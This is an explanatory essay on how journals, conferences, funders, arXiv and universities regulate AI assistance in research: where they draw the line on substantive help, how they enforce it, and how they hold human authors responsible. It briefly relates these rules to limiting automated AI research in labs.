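# Rules on AI assistance in research, and what they show about limiting AI's contribution inside AI labs

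## Who makes the rules on AI assistance, and what they regulate

Rules on AI assistance in research set out how much of a paper, peer review, grant application or coursework a person may leave to an AI system. Nearly all date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that writes fluent prose on almost any subject. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it. By January 2023, at least four articles had credited the chatbot as a co-author, according to the *Nature* news report *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023), and publishers were hurrying to respond.

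Most of these rules depend on a contribution line, the boundary between AI help that the rule allows and AI help that counts as doing the work. In 2023, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI, allowed researchers to have a chatbot fix the grammar in a paragraph they had written, but not to give it three bullet points and paste its paragraph into the paper. ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* grouped light editing by an LLM with Grammarly and machine translation, and objected only to text that the model had produced outright. Many real drafts fall between these two cases, and most of the problems arise with them.

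A similar line matters to frontier labs, the companies developing the most capable general AI models. Some people want to limit automated AI research, in which AI systems develop further AI systems. Anyone enforcing such a limit would have to distinguish an engineer whose AI tidied up some code from one whose AI chose the experiment, ran it and interpreted the result. Academic institutions have spent four years trying to make a comparable distinction, with real penalties and some published numbers. Labs differ from journals, so this experience may or may not carry over.

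### Who has power over whom

A journal's editors can refuse a paper or, after publication, retract it, which formally declares that readers should no longer rely on it. Journals differ in who writes their AI rules. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion in which five editors of statistical and medical journals compared their policies at the Joint Statistical Meetings, an annual conference, in August 2026. *Statistics in Medicine* follows the policy of its publisher, Wiley. *The American Statistician* follows the requirements of a professional society, the American Statistical Association. The *Journal of Data Science* has its own policy, while the *Annals of Statistics* had no AI rule at the time and relied on its general standards for authorship and confidentiality.

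Two committees influence many journals without handling any manuscripts themselves. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations for medical journals. In *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it tells journals to adopt an AI policy that follows its principles and to make editors, reviewers and authors aware of that policy. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors on misconduct, including when to retract, but relies on them to act on the advice. In its 2025 guidelines, COPE recommends retraction for several kinds of misrepresentation, including "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

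In machine learning, researchers publish much of their main work at conferences, so conference organisers do the job that editors do in other fields. Their quickest sanction is desk rejection, which means turning down a submission without full peer review. They also need an enormous number of reviewers, whom they find through reciprocal reviewing, where authors must review other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. At ICML, authors must nominate one qualified reviewer for each submission, and anyone who submits four or more papers must take on a reviewing or organising role. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warned that reviewers who fail in their duties might have all their own papers desk-rejected.

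This gives the organisers leverage over people who are otherwise unpaid volunteers, and they used it in March 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that they desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had used an LLM after agreeing not to. The other 108 of the 506 reviewers they caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so the organisers had no paper to reject. They could only delete the offending reviews and, if an LLM had a part in more than half of someone's reviews, remove that person from the reviewer pool. The rejections also penalised every co-author of the rejected papers. When authors abuse the process, for example by submitting low-quality AI-generated papers, ICML's organisers may go further and reject every submission by anyone who co-wrote the offending paper, including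 a senior co-author who knew nothing about the abuse.

Preprint servers host papers before peer review. The best known, arXiv, covers physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields. It can decline to post a paper and suspend the person who submitted it. Since May 2026, an author who submits unchecked LLM output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risks a one-year ban. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that after the ban, arXiv would accept the author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this requirement only in some cases and typically lifts it after three such papers.

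A ban from arXiv probably harms a computer scientist more than the server's stated mission would suggest. That mission is to share papers quickly and freely, without checking their quality. But as the research-integrity scholar Reese Richardson told Times Higher Education, having a paper on arXiv can itself confer status in fields such as AI, where the server is arguably taking over part of the role of journals and conferences.

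Funders control money, so their penalties are heavy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, refuses to consider applications that AI has "substantially developed". If NIH finds out only after making an award, it can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant, according to its policy notice (NIH, 2025). It can also refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, the federal office that handles misconduct in biomedical research.

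Universities examine and discipline students, and in January 2023 the Paris university Sciences Po threatened penalties as severe as exclusion for using ChatGPT. Universities also employ researchers, so other rule-makers send them their worst cases. For instance, if an author adds someone's name to a paper without their knowledge, arXiv generally refers the author to the relevant institution. Some universities also check proposals on funders' behalf. The University of California, San Francisco makes its investigators certify, before a proposal goes out, that AI did not substantially develop it, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

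### Four activities with different rules

The same institution often sets different rules for different activities because they raise different concerns. With papers, the main concerns are whether the text is accurate and whether a person is accountable for it. Publishers have therefore tended to let authors use AI as long as they disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript or grant application into a chatbot may be giving someone else's confidential work to an outside company. In June 2023, NIH prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, reasoning that nobody can guarantee where such tools send or store the data. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) also announced that reviewers would have to sign a revised confidentiality agreement.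 NIH may grant exceptions for technology that people need for accessibility. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) raised the same concern that December in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023). The other objection to using AI in review is that an editor picks a reviewer for that person's judgement, and a reviewer who delegates the assessment has not supplied it.

ICML's 2026 rules for reviewers show how hard it is to satisfy both those who want LLMs banned from reviewing and those who want to use them. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies that ran side by side. Policy A banned LLMs from reviewing entirely. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to suggest an outline for the review. The organisers had surveyed past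 reviewers in November 2025 and found little sign of consensus. In the survey closest to the final design, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive version, though these figures are rough because only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied.

Policy B also complicates enforcement. A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it. A false positive occurs when a check flags work that complied with the rules. A familiar example is a human-written review that a detector mistakes for AI text. If the rules permit polishing, a false positive can also occur when the detector correctly identifies an LLM's wording, because the reviewer may have used the LLM only to polish. Agarwal and colleagues noted that allowing polishing would rule out certain detection tools, but they allowed it because about 70% of respondents said they were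 likely to use an LLM that way.

Grant applications raise concerns about originality, since a funder is paying for the applicants' own ideas, and about volume. NIH reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. A university sets an essay to find out whether the student can write it, and the essay has little use once it has been marked. Help that would be harmless in a journal article can therefore defeat the purpose of an assessment.

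### From the first bans to the rules of 2026

The first reactions came within about six weeks of one another, and they conflicted. ICML's ban on generated text caused an argument at the start of January 2023. VentureBeat quoted a doctoral student who used LLMs as a non-native English speaker and compared them to Photoshop, a tool with both legitimate and nefarious uses. The organisers then clarified that editing was fine. They said they would run no automated checks that year and would investigate a paper only if someone raised a significant concern, following the same process as for plagiarism. They acknowledged that the ban was a precaution, because ChatGPT was less than two months old and they had not had time to work out what it meant for publishing.

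The same month, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, refused to accept an LLM as an author but let researchers use one if they documented it, according to NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023). *Science* announced a stricter policy on 26 January in the editorial *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023). The journal prohibited all AI-generated text, figures and images and declared that a breach would be scientific misconduct, on a par with plagiarism.

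Sciences Po announced its ban on ChatGPT on 27 January to prevent fraud and plagiarism, according to Reuters' *Top French university bans use of ChatGPT to prevent plagiarism* (2023). The ban was narrower than the headlines suggested, because it forbade students to use the software "without transparent referencing", except in supervised course work. SABC News noted that the university did not specify how it would track usage. On 31 January, arXiv told authors to report any significant use of AI text tools and reminded them that they were responsible for everything in their papers (policy reproduced in UKSG, 2023). COPE (2023) took a similar position for journals on 13 February.

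Purdy compared publishers' policies in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* and found that every policy in the study except that of *Science* allowed AI-generated content. The ban at *Science* lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023, the *Science* journals began to accept AI-assisted text and figures from authors who disclosed the use in the cover letter and the acknowledgements and gave the full prompt and the version of the tool. Reviewers still could not use AI, and authors still needed the editors' explicit permission to use AI-generated images.

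Two of the journal's senior editors, Holden Thorp and Valda Vinson, described the original rule as a cautious position that they had held while waiting to see what scientists would accept, so this reversal doesn't prove that nobody could enforce the ban. They also pointed to policy changes at ICMJE and other editors' organisations, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported. By the start of 2026, *Science* was using some AI tools itself. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) mentions a collaboration with DataSeer to check whether authors were sharing their data and code as the journal requires.

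Universities were taking a similar approach. On 3 July 2023 the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, published *Principles on the use of generative AI tools in education*, which aimed to make the tools useful to students and staff.

The rules of 2025 and 2026 are longer and carry more penalties. NIH published its policy on AI-developed applications on 5 August 2025, effective from the 25 September deadline. The policy also limits each investigator to six applications per year. ICML announced its two reviewing policies on 10 December 2025 and the resulting desk rejections on 18 March 2026. ICMJE (2026) gave AI its own section in the January update of its recommendations. In May 2026, NIH (2026) and the Office of Research Integrity listed situations in which AI use might amount to misconduct, such as passing off generated data as real measurements.

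The arXiv ban, also from May 2026, punishes faults such as plagiarised content, errors and incorrect references. arXiv had already held authors responsible for these in January 2023, in nearly the same words, and Sigurðsson called the ban a matter of enforcement. But the load on moderators had grown. In March 2026 arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time, and the number it had to hold back for checking was rising faster than the number it rejected.

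By August 2026 the editors at the Joint Statistical Meetings agreed that authors should disclose any significant AI help and take responsibility for the whole paper. According to Yan and colleagues, the editors could not agree on where routine help ends. One was comfortable with AI assistance on proofs and research ideas, while another had reservations about using it for ideas at all.

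## Defining substantive assistance

The written rules, like the statistics editors, differ on where routine help ends. To settle this, rule-makers need to define substantive assistance, meaning AI help that shapes the ideas, argument, judgement or main text of a piece of work and doesn't just correct its language.

Some rules use the word "substantive" without defining it, leaving authors to decide what counts. UTFLR's *Generative AI Use Policy*, which covers submissions to a Toronto law review, requires authors to disclose "any substantive use" of AI in research, writing and editing. An author who had a chatbot reword two clumsy sentences could reasonably decide that this counts or that it doesn't. More specific rules set the threshold by how much text AI produced, which tasks the author gave it, or where the ideas came from.

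### Amount, task and origin

*Science* tried banning all AI text in 2023. Most publishers now set the limit with a word such as "substantially". According to Yan and colleagues' summary, Wiley requires disclosure when AI "substantially edits, develops, or translates any part of a manuscript", but exempts basic help with spelling and grammar. Because the rule covers "any part", one heavily reworked paragraph is enough to require disclosure. But "substantially" could refer to how many words changed or to how much the change mattered, and "develops" seems to cover ideas as well as text. Much more money is at stake in NIH's ban on "substantially developed" applications, which has the same ambiguity.

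Amsterdam University Press' *AI Policy* requires authors to disclose even the use of AI for proofreading and brainstorming, so they don't have to decide whether the assistance was substantive. This rule is easier to apply, but editors then have to pick out the important disclosures from many trivial ones.

A more basic flaw in any measure of amount is that it ignores importance. One AI-written sentence might contain a paper's central claim, while three pages of AI-written background might be dispensable. The statistics editors repeatedly considered whether the authors understood the work, had checked it and had contributed something identifiable. They did not define acceptable use by the quantity of generated text or code alone.

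Rules about tasks can leave the meaning of "substantive" unclear, even though they seem easier to follow. The Goettingen Journal of International Law's *We've Updated Our Article Guidelines* (2025) lets authors use AI for language editing, citation management and outlining, but not for "drafting any part of the substantive content". The Review of International Affairs' *Policy on the use of generative AI tools* is stricter, permitting help with language only and banning AI from data analysis, interpreting results and drafting "substantive sections". Both policies use "substantive" in the rules that were supposed to explain it, so an author may not know whether a summary of the facts of a court case counts. It's also odd to call outlining non-substantive, because an outline settles which arguments a paper makes and in what order.

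The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) relies less on that word. According to Yan and colleagues, it allows AI in research and manuscript preparation with full disclosure, but prohibits it for drafting opinion articles, letters and responses to peer reviewers, and for clinical images. An opinion article has little point if the opinion isn't the author's, so a rule based on article type partly removes the need to define substantive assistance.

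Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes AI that creates content "from scratch using only a prompt" from tools that act on existing text, such as spelling correctors and translators. This division was clear when they were separate products, but a chatbot now does both, and a prompt can include a complete first draft.

The remaining approach is to judge assistance by who came up with the ideas. The International and Comparative Law Review's *Use of AI* forbids authors to have AI "formulate original research conclusions". The philosophy journal *Ethics* has a more detailed policy, reproduced in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. Under this policy, an author who asks a chatbot for objections to a thesis and presents them as their own has committed plagiarism. Citing the chatbot may not be enough, because the objection may come from a philosopher whose work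 was in the training data. The author may then need to find and cite that philosopher. The editors may also consider content that doesn't originate with the author "less desirable and publishable", other things being equal.

Readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, soon found problems with this. One pointed out that most of the ideas in any philosophy paper come from somebody else. Fritz Allhoff asked what happens when a scholar cites a book whose author got the idea from an uncredited conversation. He also thought a chatbot could tell the user where an objection came from. Daniel Weltman doubted it could do so accurately, since training obscures the link between a particular source and a particular output. If Weltman is right, an honest author may be unable to do what *Ethics* asks.

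### How ICML split judgement from understanding

Peer review should be an easier case, because a reviewer's main contribution is a judgement about the paper. When ICML's organisers drafted their 2026 rules, their top priority was to stop reviewers from delegating the evaluation of papers or the writing of reviews. Agarwal and colleagues report that some senior members of the field had told the organisers that earlier conferences' total bans were unrealistic, while others had stressed that delegated reviews were worse and made authors distrust the process.

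Policy A is the total ban. Under the permissive Policy B, according to ICML, a reviewer may give the submission to a "privacy-compliant" LLM, meaning one that doesn't train on the data and limits how long it keeps it. The reviewer may then ask clarifying questions about the paper, ask about background concepts, have the LLM find related work and identify overlaps, and have it polish the finished review. The reviewer may not ask the LLM to:

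- summarise the paper
- assess its quality or significance, or identify its strengths and weaknesses
- suggest key points, an outline or questions for the authors
- write the review

ICML also gave an example of how to work within these limits. The reviewer reads the paper, asking an LLM about the mathematics and related work as needed. The reviewer then writes the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, the overall judgement with three main reasons, and the questions for the authors without the LLM, and uses it again only to polish the wording. This example is probably more useful than the lists, because a reviewer who isn't sure what counts as "judgement" can still follow an instruction to close the chatbot before writing down what is wrong with the paper.

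The organisers' two surveys of past reviewers shaped the details. The first went to 1,100 people, of whom 150 replied. It offered a choice between a permissive policy and a "conservative" one that still allowed limited LLM use. Several respondents asked why the organisers weren't considering a complete ban, and the organisers then ran a second survey that included one. About half of the respondents would require Policy A for their own papers, and about half would allow Policy B.

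ICML's organisers also used the surveys to decide what Policy B would permit, basing the rules partly on principle and partly on what reviewers already did. They had been unsure whether to allow polishing, but about 40% of respondents said that they would be hampered without LLM help in writing and might stop reviewing. The most popular uses were polishing, clarifying concepts and searching for related work, and Policy B allows all three. Summarising was the next most popular, but the organisers did not allow it because they thought it conflicted with keeping human assessment at the centre.

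Authors could then require Policy A or allow B, reviewers could state a preference, and ICML matched papers with reviewers accordingly. Reviewers who preferred A always got it, while those who preferred B might get either. A reviewer whose own paper required A also had to be willing to review under A, a rule that respondents overwhelmingly considered fair. The organisers hoped that people who had mostly chosen the ban would be less inclined to break it. They also reserved the right to assign some reviewers at random, to check whether the two groups scored papers differently.

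The hardest case under Policy B is a clarifying question whose answer contains a criticism. Suppose a reviewer asks the LLM why a theorem assumes that the noise in the data is bounded, which is a permitted question about the mathematics. The LLM replies that the proof fails without the assumption and that the paper's experiments violate it. The reviewer now knows about a serious weakness without having asked for one, and it would be irresponsible to leave it out of the review. The same thing can happen when a reviewer asks about related work, because an overlap with an earlier paper is often the main evidence that a submission isn't new.

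ICML's lists cover what a reviewer may ask, but barely address answers that go beyond the question. One sensible reading is that reviewers may use an extra point from such an answer after checking it and deciding for themselves how much it matters. However, a reviewer could get much the same result as delegating the critique by asking a long series of innocent-looking questions. The organisers admitted they couldn't realistically enforce parts of Policy B, such as the privacy requirement, and would have to rely on reviewers' honesty.

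### Five authors submit the same paragraph

A thought experiment shows how much these definitions differ. Five authors submit identical four-sentence paragraphs that object to a well-known argument.

- Ada thought of the objection and wrote the paragraph without AI.
- Ben wrote it in Portuguese and had an LLM translate it.
- Clara wrote twelve rambling sentences and had an LLM cut them to four.
- David wrote three bullet points and had an LLM turn them into prose.
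- Elif asked an LLM for objections, chose one and wrote every word herself.

The table applies ICML's 2023 rule for papers, Wiley's disclosure rule, the ban on AI drafting at the Goettingen Journal of International Law, and the policy of the journal *Ethics*. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Author | ICML, 2023 | Wiley | Ban on AI drafting | *Ethics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Allowed | Nothing to disclose | Allowed | Allowed |
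| Ben | Allowed | Must disclose | Unclear | Unclear |
| Clara | Unclear | Must disclose | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| David | Forbidden | Must disclose | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Elif | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Must disclose, and may have to find the source |

A rule about text applies to David, who had the idea himself, but not to Elif, who got hers from a machine. *Ethics* is strictest about Elif's case. An institution that wants to limit AI's contribution has to decide whether it cares more about words or ideas, because a rule aimed at one can miss the other.

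Ben's case depends on whether translation is more like spelling correction or more like writing. ICML in 2023 and the Programming Journal grouped translation with spelling and grammar tools, while Wiley lists it as a use to disclose. A reader of Daily Nous asked whether authors could have ChatGPT translate their work for *Ethics* without disclosing it. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, did not answer that question directly before leaving the discussion.

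Portmore was clearer about editing. He compared a chatbot that helps an author fix a sentence to a thesaurus or a copy-editor, and thought the words were still the author's own. One reader objected that rewording can change what a sentence means, so nobody can neatly separate presentation from substance. Clara's edit is a hard case for that distinction, because cutting two-thirds of a paragraph involves deciding which points matter. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher and journal editor, suspected that scholars had long failed to acknowledge extensive editing by other people, and thought they should credit such help whether it came from a person or an AI.

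Weatherson also wondered whether turning bullet points into prose, as David did, was just an extreme form of editing. Another reader replied that it almost always requires enough new writing to count as writing. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) defends people like David with a "senior author" analogy. It argues that this kind of use meets the accepted criteria for authorship in many fields, so either institutions should accept it or the criteria need fundamental revision. The argument is strongest in subjects such as medicine and physics, where people are routinely listed as authors of papers they contributed no text to. It is weaker in philosophy or law, where authors often discover their argument by working out the exact wording.

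The paragraph is the same in all five cases, so its text can't show how each person produced it. A detector would have to give all five the same score, so it would either flag Ada or clear David. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need evidence such as Ben's Portuguese draft, Clara's twelve sentences or David's bullet points. Elif would be the hardest to identify, because the history of her document would look much like Ada's, with a person typing and revising. Only her conversation with the chatbot would show the difference. Asking the five to explain the objection wouldn't settle it either, since they might all understand it well.

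Minge Xie, a former editor of *The American Statistician*, argued at the statistics panel that editors should judge a paper on its merit without trying to detect how much AI went into it, provided that authors are open about their use and own the intellectual work. Portmore disagrees because he wants journals to help people understand the world by exchanging ideas they came up with themselves, so the source of a paragraph matters to him even if the words are identical. The philosopher Avram Hiller worried that this attitude makes philosophy something of a game, when its questions are important enough to justify using every available tool.

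### The European Journal of International Law's test

In July 2026, the *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) tried to weigh the human contribution to a paper against the AI's. Its policy starts from the principle that generative AI may complement human intelligence in scholarship but should not replace it. *Generating the New World* (2026), Akira Kato's critique on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the policy's two requirements. A submission must contain "a significant intellectual contribution", and the named authors' intellectual contribution must be one that "clearly outweighs the contribution of Gen AI". A paper fails the second requirement if a human who made the AI's contribution would have earned co-authorship. Editors are to interpret these rules according to best practice on authorship among legal academics.

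People had been comparing AI with human helpers for a while. In I·CONnect's *The human ChatGPT* (2024), Joseph Weiler described how the advisory boards of EJIL and another law journal, *I·CON*, had split over AI-written submissions. Some members thought a journal should publish good scholarship however the author produced it, while others called AI writing a form of plagiarism. Accepting an AI-generated article could also be unfair to someone who had done the work, because academics need publications to get jobs and promotions, and these journals turn away good papers for lack of space.

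Then one board member asked how using ChatGPT differed from using research assistants. Weiler thought a footnote of thanks was enough for an assistant who had found cases or compiled a bibliography, but an assistant who wrote the article should be an author. For the "vast grey zone" in between, he suggested asking whether a colleague who had given the same help would expect co-authorship. EJIL's test is very close to this, and its editors, Sarah Nouwen and Michael Waibel, also explained it as an analogy. Their editorial, which appears on EJIL: Talk!'s *Michael Waibel* page, opens by mentioning that they wrote it themselves with the help of a grammar-check program.

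The analogy fits the five authors reasonably well. A colleague who tightened Clara's prose wouldn't expect co-authorship, and one who offered Elif a single objection would usually get a footnote. A colleague who wrote David's whole article from his notes would have a strong claim to co-authorship.

Kato first objects that legal academics don't have a practice clear enough to borrow. Even collecting relevant literature requires judgements about relevance, which may be partly normative. Weiler had recommended discussing co-authorship with assistants at the outset, which suggested to Kato that someone who took no part in the research can't easily decide the matter afterwards. Weiler's own evidence supports Kato's objection. He reproduced principles from the German association of public-law scholars under which it is dishonest for a professor to publish an employee's draft as sole author, but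 he reported that doing so was still quite common in Germany and elsewhere.

Kato also doubts the analogy itself, noting that EJIL uses the word "intellectual" for only one side of it. When a research assistant contributes too much, the professor can add the assistant's name and publish. But EJIL, like other journals, won't accept AI as an author, so the same amount of help from AI makes the paper unpublishable. An audience member at the statistics panel asked how to assign credit if a powerful system produced correct and creative research. Two of the editors acknowledged that AI might eventually supply a major share of a paper's intellectual content and that current authorship rules can't accommodate this.

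Most prominent international law journals require authors to disclose all but minimal uses of AI and hold them responsible for the work, without comparing AI's contribution with theirs. Finally, Kato fears that if a leading journal combines an unclear hurdle with severe sanctions, others may copy it and discourage useful changes in how scholars work. Niccolò Ridi was less critical, calling the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow" in a post listed on EJIL: Talk!'s *Artificial Intelligence* page.

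Other critics reject the idea of weighing human against machine contributions. The international lawyer Jean d'Aspremont (2026), in *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, argues that editorial policies based on suspicion of AI protect a romantic myth of the sovereign author, and that writing was never as unmediated as the myth suggests. He thinks academics would have better grounds for objecting to AI's environmental impact or the concentration of capital behind it. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, calls comparing human and machine shares "the wrong arithmetic" and would instead ask whether the author can still understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work. This test fits David and Elif better than counting sentences does. But it would also accept work from an author who delegated nearly everything to AI and then studied the result carefully,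 which is the kind of work EJIL wanted to exclude.

### Vague standards and total bans

There is a good argument for a vague rule, although EJIL's critics want a clearer one. Research is unpredictable, as Weiler pointed out. An assistant hired to review the literature may make such sharp observations that the project becomes a joint paper, and a list of tasks drawn up beforehand would not have covered this. AI tools also change quickly. Portmore said the editors of *Ethics* could not hope to foresee how things would develop, so they offered principles and left individuals responsible for following them.

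Vagueness also helps people who disagree to act together. In 2026, more than thirty international relations journals declared that they value human intellectual labour over AI in what they publish, under the slogan "IA over AI" (Intellectual Authorship over Artificial Intelligence). Each journal keeps its own detailed policy. Fewer journals would presumably have signed a common list of forbidden tasks.

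Unclear rules mainly burden conscientious authors, who have to guess what is allowed. Ciarb, a professional body for arbitrators, published a detailed policy for its journal partly so that authors would know how far they could use AI before they started work. One reader took the *Ethics* policy to ban practically all AI use in writing, until Portmore explained in the comments that it did not. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thought that different people could read the same text as banning AI help with diagrams and editing, allowing it with an acknowledgement, or allowing it without one. These readers were professional philosophers with an interest in the subject, so busy authors are unlikely to do better.

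A total ban removes most of the guesswork about which uses are allowed. The journal Eolas, which covers medieval Ireland, forbids AI in peer review because it regards reviewing as a relationship between scholars, and in published book reviews because it regards them as a conversation. Its reviewers don't have to work out whether a question they put to an LLM is clarifying or critical. A ban also simplifies enforcement, since proof that a reviewer used an LLM is proof of a breach, whereas under ICML's Policy B it would establish very little.

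Even so, a ban needs a definition of AI. The *AI policy* of OLH, an open-access humanities publisher, notes that software can include generative AI so seamlessly that users don't realise they are using it, and concludes that authors can't feasibly know and declare every use. ICML had to make an exception to Policy A for "inadvertent use" in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. This grey area is much smaller than the one around "judgement", but whether a use was inadvertent depends on what the reviewer knew, which is hard to prove.

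The larger objection is that a ban forbids much harmless help. A reviewer with weak English can't use AI to make a careful report readable, and ICML's surveys suggest that some such reviewers would quit reviewing. ICML could impose a strict ban on some reviewers because it could offer many of the others a more permissive policy.

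## Holding authors responsible for the result

Rule-makers disagree about how much AI help is too much, but nearly all of them refuse to list an AI system as an author and hold the human authors responsible for the whole paper, including any part that an AI wrote. Even rules that permit almost any use of AI include both requirements. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) finds both at ICMJE, COPE and *Nature*.

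### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Authors must be able to answer for their work, which means explaining it, defending it and taking the consequences if it is wrong.
2. An AI system can't do that, so it can't be an author.
3. Somebody has to answer for everything in a paper, so the human authors answer for all of it, however they produced it.

The requirement that authors answer for their work is hard to apply to large collaborations. Mirończuk reports Levy's argument that in some heavily collaborative science, nobody can answer for the paper as a whole. If those people still count as authors, the same inability can't be the reason to disqualify an AI. arXiv also makes an exception for large collaborations. If a paper from a team of thousands broke its rules, arXiv would leave the team to find and discipline whoever had posted it without clearance,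 rather than suspend everyone on the author list, according to CERN Courier. Mirończuk proposes that each author need only be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution.

The claim that an AI can't answer for a paper is also less obvious than it was in 2023. A current model can often explain a proof and respond to criticism of it, perhaps better than the person who submitted it. Mirończuk says models can't understand or defend claims at all, but many people would dispute that. The claim is easier to defend if it rests on consequences. The threat of a ban gives a researcher a reason to check the references, but it doesn't give a model one, because a model has no career to lose.

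Holding a person responsible for a paper makes them punishable for its errors, but doesn't make them able to check the work. Mirończuk calls responsibility "merely nominal" when the author has no real grasp of the reasons behind a claim. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, seems prepared to accept nominal responsibility. *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* states that even in the extreme case where an LLM produces an entire piece of research, "we still require a human author for accountability", though that author might contribute little beyond taking the blame.

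### From responsibility to an output rule

Once authors are responsible for everything in a paper, organisers can stop asking who wrote what. They can adopt an output rule, under which they penalise a fault visible in the finished work, such as an invented reference, regardless of how it got there.

Invented references suit this approach because anyone can check whether a paper exists. LLMs often "hallucinate" citations that look right but refer to no real paper. *Nature*'s feature on invented citations (2026) describes "Frankenstein" references that combine fragments of genuine publications. It also warns that human and machine errors can overlap, so a bad reference doesn't always prove that someone used AI.

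The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) avoids that problem. Its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* treats a non-existent source as an ethics violation "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so the organisers don't have to determine where the reference came from.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv's ban is not quite a pure output rule. Thomas Dietterich, then chair of its computer science section, announced the ban in a thread on X on 14 May 2026. Dietterich (2026) started from authors' existing responsibility for their papers, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". But the ban itself requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what an LLM had generated. Someone who garbled a reference by hand therefore has a defence at arXiv that they wouldn't have at ACL.

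Dietterich's examples of such evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and LLM remarks left in the text. One remark is an offer to revise the summary just written, and another is a note that the data in a table is only illustrative and needs replacing with real numbers from the experiments. The second is far worse than a bad citation because it suggests that the paper's results are made up.

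arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can complain about any that get through. A moderator has to flag the problem and a section chair has to confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes the penalty, according to Ha (2026) at TechCrunch. One offence is enough. Authors can appeal, although arXiv's general terms for conduct violations warn that an appeal isn't available in every case. All co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be on the paper.

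arXiv had penalised people for this before, but without a standard sanction. Dietterich told *Nature*, for *Researchers who use hallucinated references to face arXiv ban* (2026), that it was publicising the penalty as a deterrent. He defended its severity by asking what else authors had failed to check if they hadn't checked "these simple things".

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks this inference goes too far. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, he agrees that people should think less of authors who include AI-generated references, but compares the offence to speeding, which is punished with a ticket, not the death penalty. Other X users called him a fraud for saying so. Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI peer review company, objected that banned researchers would post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason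 for arXiv to host the work.

Research-integrity scholar Reese Richardson doubted that punishment could work on the scale required. He pointed to a study co-written by arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025, Times Higher Education reported.

Submissions kept rising after the ban. arXiv's monthly total stayed near 30,000 until July 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), and then reached 40,363 in September. On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv blamed a surge of narrow papers, single studies split into several articles, and "dense, AI-written papers". The ban would not cover such papers if their references had no errors.

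The cap limits submissions, which are easy to count, instead of AI help itself. It treats good and bad papers alike, and Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, admitted that it delays many sound ones. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland warned that co-authors could get around it by taking turns to submit. arXiv still received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't show that either measure failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived otherwise.

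### How ICLR enforced its policy

ICLR's 2026 policy made authors and reviewers responsible for anything an LLM produced for them, and required them to disclose its use. After complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, the organisers decided to run AI detectors on both, but only to choose which needed a closer look. ICLR's *Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* promised that the conference would act only when an area chair (a researcher who oversees a group of papers and their reviewers) found concrete evidence, such as false claims or hallucinated references.

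*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes how the conference checked references. Software extracted each paper's references and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many references, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs examined the flagged references and then the programme chairs, who run the selection process, checked every one. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

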